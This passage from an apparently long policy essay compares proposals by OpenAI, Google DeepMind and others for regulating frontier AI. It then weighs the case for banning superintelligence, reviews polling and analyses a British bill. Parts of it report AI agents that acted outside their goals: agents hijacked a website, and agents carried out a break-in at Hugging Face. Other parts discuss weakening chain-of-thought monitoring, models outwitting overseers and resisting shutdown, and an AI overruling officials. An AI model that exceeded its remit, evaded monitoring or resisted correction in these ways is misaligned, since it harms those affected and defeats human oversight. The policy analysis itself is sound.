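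OpenAI proposes exempting models below the frontier, whether they are closed or open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Lehane writes that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost and control and do not reach the frontier. He expects open models to approach today's frontier, but does not say how an open model at the frontier should be treated. That case is harder because a developer cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers.

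His request on incidents is more specific. He wants a developer to promptly notify another organisation in writing if its model, during development or testing, gets past that organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI's own record shows why a legal duty might help. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* carried a Reuters report that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks but had not made it public. Under a rule like Lehane's, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the site's owner promptly.

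### Altman's international forum

Altman proposed an international AI forum led by the United States at the G7 summit in June, where AI executives discussed it with heads of state over lunch, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, so the plan relies on other countries wanting American AI. Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports.

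it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence* names aviation standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as his models. The nuclear comparison fits the incentive reasonably well, since countries that accept the agency's inspections can get help with civil nuclear technology. But the offer is worth most to countries with no frontier AI of their own. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. A developer in that position loses little by staying outside the forum, and so do its customers.

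### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman turned from testing models to how capable AI should become. They still think it imperative to build smarter AI, and they want companies and countries to keep competing. But they propose two principles on which developers should base common standards for superintelligence.

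One proposal would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows, and as people become more capable. The other proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The safeguards rule alone would let a developer keep going for as long as it passed its checks, whereas a ceiling would stop it even if it had passed every one. A ceiling also differs from the yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023, under which AI would still eventually pass any given level. Altman expects the safeguards to matter first. In a post on X that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, he wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than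 people AI should be.

Monitorability is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on it, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman expects this method to become less reliable as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. A developer might then have to give up a more efficient design to keep its model readable, and few would do so unless their competitors did too. Even good monitoring is only part of safety, because someone still has to act on what it finds.

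OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to mark the thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. OpenAI has published its own scores.

The rest of the proposal is still vague. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They also give no date for agreeing on any of this. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He and Brockman leave the ceiling to society, as OpenAI did in 2023, when it wrote in *Governance of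 superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. OpenAI admitted then that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this, and the new statement does not propose one.

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to commit to the same. As evidence of good faith, they point to OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". But they mention this to argue for shared standards, which also suggests that OpenAI would find it hard to stop for long while others continued. They do not say what OpenAI would do if another developer refused.

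### Could a perfectly aligned system escape control?

The case for a ceiling rests on Altman and Brockman's claim that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They do not explain why, but the reasoning probably runs along these lines. To control a system, people must be able to judge what it is doing and correct it, and they cannot judge work they do not understand. Alignment affects what the system tries to do but does not improve people's understanding of it. People could therefore lose control of a system that was not trying to harm them.

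Whether this claim makes sense depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. If it means that the system does whatever its developers intend, and they intend it to take instructions and let people switch it off, then the claim contradicts itself, because a system that escaped their control would not have been perfectly aligned. The claim makes more sense if alignment means sharing people's goals. For example, an AI that runs a country's hospitals and aims to keep patients alive might overrule the health minister because it correctly predicts that her plan would lead to more deaths. The minister would then have lost control even though the AI's aims were good.

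A weaker form of the problem affects even an obedient system. Suppose an AI writes an economic plan too complex for any official to follow and asks for approval. The officials can veto it, but they have no basis for judging whether they should. Every earlier plan has worked, so they approve this one too. Altman seems worried about something similar. Business Today reports that he and Brockman strongly disagree with a gradual handover of control to AI, and that Altman wants companies to guard against accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones.

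Altman and Brockman claim only that a system with broad powers "may" be beyond control if no human expert could assess its work. People already control many things they do not understand, but this is not a decisive objection. Patients cannot check a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can. Anyone can switch off a chess program that beats every grandmaster, but that program only plays chess. Neither example is much like the system Altman and Brockman describe. Another AI might be able to assess that system's work, but people would then have to trust the other AI.

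The argument gives less support to a ceiling as the remedy, because how much control people lose depends on the authority they hand over as well as on how intelligent the system is. A company under competitive pressure could let a system only slightly more capable than its managers make important decisions, and a ceiling would allow that. Limits on what AI may decide would address this risk more directly.

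The first principle also contains a tension. If even perfect alignment is not enough, greater confidence in alignment cannot by itself justify raising the ceiling. Better human understanding would justify it, perhaps through tools that let people follow a more capable system's reasoning. Monitorability is therefore a sensible place to start, whatever one thinks of the rest.

### Google DeepMind's standards body

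Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, after months of discussing it with the Trump administration, European officials and other developers. He modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body choose benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first share them with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved.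 Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

The body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading researchers and run large-scale tests. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of its board members to be independent and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. The body would initially write its tests with the developers. Later it would create its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

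The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, and exempt all others. This is clearer than OpenAI's position on open models, but the rules' coverage would depend on how the body updates its benchmarks. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If the threshold rises with the best models, an open model with those abilities might by then be exempt. The body could prevent this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability.

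Hassabis's plan concentrates on release. He encourages developers to protect their systems and vet key staff, but he proposes nothing like Amodei's waiting period or risk assessments before training. The body he proposes could go further and coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide or whether a company could refuse. Federal oversight might ease the competition-law problem that a private agreement to slow down would face.

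The proposal was more popular in Washington than Amodei's. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who later dismissed Anthropic's plan as regulatory capture, said the proposal had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

FINRA's record is less encouraging. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said its fines are too low and some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokers, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in finding misconduct. An AI body could depend more on the companies it regulates,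 because only a few would fund it and each would contribute a large share of its budget.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. Hassabis says only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests work. Without a date or an agreed standard of reliability, a developer that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they were not ready.

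Foreign developers would have a reason to take part only if they wanted American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* expresses doubt that Chinese companies would heed an American body, and notes that China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without needing access to the American market.

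### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft backed Hassabis's plan in July, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, both endorsed it. Their support matters commercially as well as politically, because Microsoft would presumably help pay for the proposed body and submit models to it.

Suleyman calls his own goal "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that he leads a Microsoft team that aims to build advanced AI that serves people, and to develop safety guardrails alongside its capabilities. This puts Microsoft among the companies that want to build superintelligence under conditions, and at odds with those who want to prohibit it. But the phrase describes an intention, and a regulator would still need to know which abilities a humanist system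 must not have and how to test for them.

The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, called Hassabis's plan "a good starting point for discussions". According to Infobae, Musk agreed with Altman and Amodei in September that companies should slow down to assess the risks. Musk did not commit xAI in either remark to a particular regulator or a specific length of delay.

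Meta's position is less clear. Axios reported in July that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was working on a memo about regulation. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter on pacing, but as an individual.

### How the proposals compare

Hassabis considers his plan very compatible with Amodei's and Altman's ideas, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". They agree on outside testing, and the table shows where they differ. A dash marks a point that the statements described above leave open.

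| Company | Who tests | Who can block a release | Preemption of state laws | Open models | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency or authorised private testers | The federal government, from the start | Mainly a federal floor; states could go further in most areas | Tested like any other model above the compute threshold | Coordination among democracies, then an attempt to include authoritarian governments |
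| OpenAI | CAISI, with independent assessors | Nobody under the June blueprint; no enforcer named in November | Requested in June for frontier safety; supports state laws until Congress acts | No rules aimed at open models as such; frontier open models unclear | US-led forum that offers access to AI in return for following its standards |
| Google DeepMind | Industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The standards body, once its tests become mandatory | — | Covered if frontier-class | US body as the basis for shared international standards |
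| Microsoft | Endorses Hassabis's standards body | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | Musk calls Hassabis's plan a starting point | — | — | — | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | — | — |

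## The argument for an international ban

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they met certain conditions. Campaigners for a ban reply that no set of tests or audits can make superintelligence safe while nobody knows how to control it. One of the most active is Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that drafts bills and lobbies legislators. The campaigners' argument runs roughly as follows:

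1. Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and losing control of it could kill everyone.
2. A superintelligence built anywhere would therefore endanger people everywhere.
3. Competition stops any company or country from holding back for long by itself.
4. States should therefore prohibit superintelligence together, until scientists agree that people can build it safely and the public consents.

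Campaigners disagree about how long a ban should last. Some want one that governments could lift, while the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make it permanent.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They would lift the prohibition only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The statement's preamble, which thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence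 as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, both signed. This range of support is unusual, but the text is easy to sign because it doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or in which countries.

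In March 2023, FLI asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2025 Statement sets conditions instead of a time limit and does not restrict ordinary AI. thezvi, who signed it, points out that its loudest critics think superintelligence is many years away. If they are right, a sensible version of the ban would barely affect AI development for now.

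Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". According to Hardin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the condition about scientific consensus, which resembles the rule that a drug company must show its product is safe before selling it. His reading fits the condition about public buy-in less well, since drug regulators don't ask whether the public wants a drug to exist.

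### Nobody knows how to control it

Miotti writes in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) that no country, company or person knows how to control machines significantly more competent than people in every domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain why in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers do not write a model's goals into it, and a model can behave well in training even if it has learned goals its developers did not intend. If such a model became far more capable than people, it would have reason to stop them from switching it off and to take resources they need.

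Engineers usually cope with this kind of ignorance by trial and error, but Yudkowsky argued in TIME in 2023 that this cannot work for superintelligence, because nobody would survive the first critical failure to learn from it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws a comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations found this extraordinarily unlikely. He says leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence.

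In his November essay, Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Researchers may not know how to control superintelligence today, but they could still learn before anyone builds it.

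Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try is also a reply to Amodei. Methods that work on today's models might fail on a model clever enough to recognise a test and outwit its overseers, and no safe experiment can rule this out in advance. The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, but people noticed and stopped them.

The argument for a ban holds even if disaster is much less likely than Yudkowsky believes. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, says the risk from present models is low but puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hubinger's figure is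 a personal judgement, and nobody can measure the true probability, but a chance anywhere near 10% would justify drastic measures if they worked.

### A danger to everyone, whoever builds it

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that a superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every country. If nobody can control such a system, it makes no difference whether its builders are American or Chinese, or whether they mean well. Browne concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building it.

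But if some developers could control superintelligence, it would matter a great deal who they were. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and he does not want authoritarian states to reach superintelligence first. Miotti could reply that a superintelligence under firm control would still endanger everyone its owner considered an enemy. That is true, but the danger gives governments a reason to race to build superintelligence as well as a reason to agree to ban it.

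Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence. But he argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026) that they could lose control of their own military systems, which no nation wants. This argument will persuade only governments that already believe the technology is uncontrollable.

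### Why companies do not stop alone

Hunt says each company feels compelled to speed up because its competitors are doing the same. He notes that Hassabis said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed, but Hunt sees no sign that they will.

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers this effect very strong but accepts that commercial pressure also pushes companies away from safety, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

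His example is plausible for practices that cost little compared with a company's revenue. Giving up the most capable models would be different, because the company would lose the customers and recruits through whom it influences its rivals. Amodei himself wants governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitments. The employees who signed July's open letter agreed with the campaigners about competition, and few people in this debate disagree.

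### Rules or a prohibition?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that strict case-by-case regulation, an alternative to a ban, would fail because scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). A ban would spare officials from deciding whether a particular superintelligence was safe, but they would still have to decide whether a model was a superintelligence, which may be just as hard.

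Dean Ball, whose view of recursive self-improvement is closer to the developers', called the Statement counterproductive when it came out. He said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In replies collected by thezvi, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and the blogger Scott Alexander defended making statements of intent before detailed plans. These are good defences of an open letter, but a bill or treaty needs to define its terms.

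A reader of thezvi's blog raised a separate objection to the conditions for lifting a ban, asking whether any technology, from fire to the printing press, had ever met them. Most had not, but none of those inventions threatened to kill everyone at once. The objection is stronger against the demand for "broad" consensus, because the Statement gives no way to measure it and a minority of scientists could disagree indefinitely.

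The campaigners also argue that national bans are not enough. Browne points out that Britain's AI Security Institute could not protect the country from a system built elsewhere. He would start with a ban in Britain and then gather a coalition of states. Miotti would have the United States and its allies make bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and Western control over advanced chips. Hunt cites past arms treaties as evidence that governments can agree.

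### Slowing down or stopping

Miotti says that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Sanders makes the same point by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease up on the gas. Both assume that superintelligence will be equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Amodei bases his case for pacing on the opposite view, that even a year or two more of alignment research would help greatly.

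If superintelligence is three years away at the current pace and researchers need five years to learn to control it, halving the pace would give them six years, which is enough. If they need 20 years, halving the pace only postpones the disaster by three. Miotti's "nothing" is therefore too strong, unless control is impossible or would take far longer than pacing allows. But nobody knows how long it would take, and a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety does not depend on guessing correctly, although it might never end.

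Pacing can have conditions too. Amodei's November plan includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. If officials enforced a threshold that no developer could meet, the result would be a temporary prohibition. The Statement would still differ from the plan by requiring public consent and a broad scientific consensus rather than a company's compliance with a set standard. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

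Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, takes a position between the two. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and his co-author Thomas Larsen recommend a deal among all the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. They hope this would give governments time to deal with job losses and concentrated power as well as loss of control. Their plan is a form of pacing, but it needs the same kind of international agreement as a ban.

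Amodei objects that a stop is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping while they continue, and it would not apply if they verifiably stopped too. Miotti would pair an American ban with measures to prevent development elsewhere, so the objection applies to his plan only if those measures fail. It also applies to pacing, but less strongly, because a country can slow down as much as its lead allows and stay ahead, while an indefinite stop would use up any lead.

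Amodei's other two reasons would remain even if every country stopped. A ban would needlessly delay the benefits of superintelligence if it continued after people learned to build it safely, but if they can't build it safely, there will be no benefits to delay. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He and the campaigners therefore agree that nobody should build a superintelligence that is bound to escape control. While nobody knows whether safe development is possible, he would continue carefully, but they would wait for proof that satisfies people outside the company.

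He also argues against stopping "AI development", while Miotti and FLI want to stop only superintelligence. His objection applies more directly to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would also pause advanced AI until federal rules are in place.

### What a ban would cost

The most serious drawback of a ban may be delayed medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

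Supporters of a ban answer that people can have the cures without superintelligence. Hardin quotes Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, who wants AI tools that help cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their argument is convincing for a specialised program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is less convincing for systems that would plan and run whole research programmes, because the general abilities that make them useful to science may also make them dangerous. How much a ban would hold back medicine depends on how much medical progress requires AI beyond the legal limit.

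A rough calculation can weigh the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented during a delay against the reduction in extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year, in a world of just over 8 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths and permitted AI would prevent none. Each year of delay would then result in 30 million preventable deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay if it reduces it by more than about 4. Counting future generations would favour a longer delay. But a ban might not reduce the risk at all if it only meant that a less careful developer built superintelligence instead.

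A ban would also mean less economic growth. Hunt thinks governments can avoid this loss if they restrict only the most powerful models and let beneficial applications flourish. Amodei expects AI to accelerate growth greatly, so he would probably think even a narrow ban would sacrifice a lot of growth if it stopped models from improving.

Ball worries most about enforcement. As thezvi understands his argument, preventing superintelligence would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than letting companies build it. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The condition "until proven safe" concerned him because he could not see how existing research would continue under that rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the clause was added to win over people like Ball. Ball had a point,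 because someone would have to decide who may do the research needed to prove safety, and that person or body would have great power.

thezvi thinks there are other choices besides building superintelligence quickly and creating a world authority. Another commentator, Simeon, notes that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralised power. But a single violation could defeat this ban, so enforcement would have to be stricter than for most others. Miotti rejects a global regulator in favour of a coalition of strong countries. This would avoid a single world authority, but it would let a few governments decide what everyone else may build. His best defence is that superintelligence itself might concentrate power far more.

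### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its Statement. Bryson Gillette, a consultancy, conducted the poll by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines 30% who said never and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

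Probably few respondents had thought much about superhuman AI before, so the pollsters described it to them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description, which included the claim that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The answers therefore show how people react to a short briefing, and a different one might have produced different answers.

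Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the data. He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so the 95% includes people who were unsure and people happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes.

Support for a ban depends on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. This ban would have covered any system more powerful than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would view a narrower ban on superintelligence. In a separate question about smarter-than-human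 AI, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can show that it can be controlled. That is close to the Statement's condition, though people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

Several organisations ran polls in the autumn, after the summer's security incidents. Besides the poll on the Sanders and Casar bill, there was a six-country survey for Politico, described in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), and a British poll, described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Two more American polls appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

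| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Question or choice | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Public First for Politico | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, 13–15 September | Pause work on more powerful AI, or continue for its benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |
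| Opinium for LBC | UK adults, September | What should happen to development of the most powerful AI | 37% pause until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop altogether | LBC |
| YouGov for CBS News | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September | Whether to slow or stop AI | Preference for slowing; very few want a complete stop | CBS News |
| AP-NORC | US adults, published in October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

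Only the Data for Progress poll included a question about banning superintelligence, and it combined the ban with a pause, so respondents couldn't support one without the other. The other polls covered AI more broadly. Together they suggest that most people want slower AI development or stricter rules, and that many will accept a ban if the alternative is doing nothing. Few want to end AI development altogether. The campaigners don't call for that, but respondents may not distinguish superintelligence from AI in general unless the question makes the difference clear.

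People may also support limits for reasons unrelated to the campaigners' argument. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, but 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A ban on superintelligence might do little to help people who fear losing their jobs to AI that is already on sale.

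Support for acting with other countries is weaker still. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of American voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% said it should act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while about six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

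## Bills and campaigns for a ban in national parliaments

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Lawmakers in Canada had begun campaigning for a ban in June. Both bills would also restrict AI that falls well short of superintelligence, because a law that applied only once someone had built such a system would come too late. The British bill would punish people for making AI better at certain dangerous activities. The American bill would outlaw systems that already show a dangerous trait and stop companies from training large models until a new federal department was ready to regulate them. Neither bill has much chance of passing in its present form.

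### What the British bill forbids

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May, so the version Sobel presented may differ in detail, but the draft's definition of superintelligence is almost word for word the one Mondaq quotes from the bill in Parliament.

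Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Clause 7 makes it a crime to work intentionally on developing such a system or to take a reckless risk of developing one, and clause 9 makes it a crime to deploy or operate one. The draft includes no conditions for lifting the ban, unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, which would end its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied.

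The rest of the bill depends on what it calls precursors, things that could help someone build a superintelligence. It treats each kind of precursor differently.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI; the Home Secretary can add others | Major suppliers must record who uses it, and every supplier must report suspected offences |
| Skills | An AI system's ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money, or develop weapons and other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction | Bans work designed to improve these skills; developers must take precautions against improving them by accident |
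| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out with little human direction | Bans it outright |

The bill would require suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, how much capacity each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. This resembles the way banks watch for money laundering. Officials could use the records to spot an unusually large training run, but the bill sets no limit on computing power, so size alone would not make the run illegal.

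The ban on improving skills is much stricter. A company that trained a model to break into networks by itself would commit a crime even if it wanted to help network owners find weaknesses. Clause 7 rules out good intentions and compliance with a voluntary safety code as defences. A tool that people direct through each important step would probably be legal, because the ban covers only skills the AI can exercise independently.

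It is less clear what would happen to a developer that only wanted a better programming assistant. Models often improve at hacking as they improve at programming, and clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if someone's work has materially improved a listed skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped. To guide developers, the Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding hacking during training. A developer that ignored them could face a charge of recklessness as well as a fine.

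These precautions might let a company make a model better at programming without making it much better at hacking, but nobody has shown that they work for the most capable general models. If they don't, the bill would make it legally risky to build a substantially better general-purpose model in Britain, long before anyone came close to superintelligence. Campaigners who say they would leave ordinary AI alone are therefore relying on developers to find a way to separate these skills, or on regulators to interpret "material improvement" leniently.

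The clause on automated research is more permissive. It applies when an AI system sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of AI research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Researchers could keep using AI assistants if they approved the plans first. This is close to Dean Ball's distinction: the clause would ban strong recursion, in which AI develops its successor by itself, but not weak recursion, while Amodei's waiting period would restrict both.

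Under the draft's clause on skills, human involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research has no such wording, so a company might comply with it by having an employee approve plans that nobody at the company understood.

### Enforcement and penalties

The Home Secretary would run the system and could delegate enforcement to another public authority. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test any AI system, and could bar the company from watching the test. This last power is useful because a company that saw the test could train its next model to pass it.

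The Home Secretary could order a company to suspend work that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. Clause 29 also allows an emergency direction to a company that has done nothing illegal, if one of its models is approaching a dangerous level of skill. The direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. The draft does not mention warrants for inspections or a right to appeal these orders, though a company could presumably ask a court for judicial review. There is at least as much reason to worry about officials abusing these powers as about them abusing Amodei's proposed power to block models.

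The maximum sentence for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for automated AI research, would be life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. The European Union's AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover for general-purpose models. After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate the relevant model weights, data and hardware, and would normally order their destruction.

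Individual employees could also be liable, because Clause 22 treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it. To use the clause's defence, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected an offence and stayed at the company would have a weak defence. To encourage people to come forward, the Home Secretary would have to create protections for whistleblowers, and for people who report their own accidents after taking the required precautions.

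The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the British military could not claim an exemption to build a superintelligence. The bill would probably cover a model that Google DeepMind's staff designed at its London headquarters, even if the chips were in America, because a substantial part of the technical work would take place in Britain. But the prohibitions do not apply to work done wholly abroad, so Google could move that work to another country. Britain would then lose jobs and tax revenue, and the danger to the British public would remain.

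### The duty to seek a treaty

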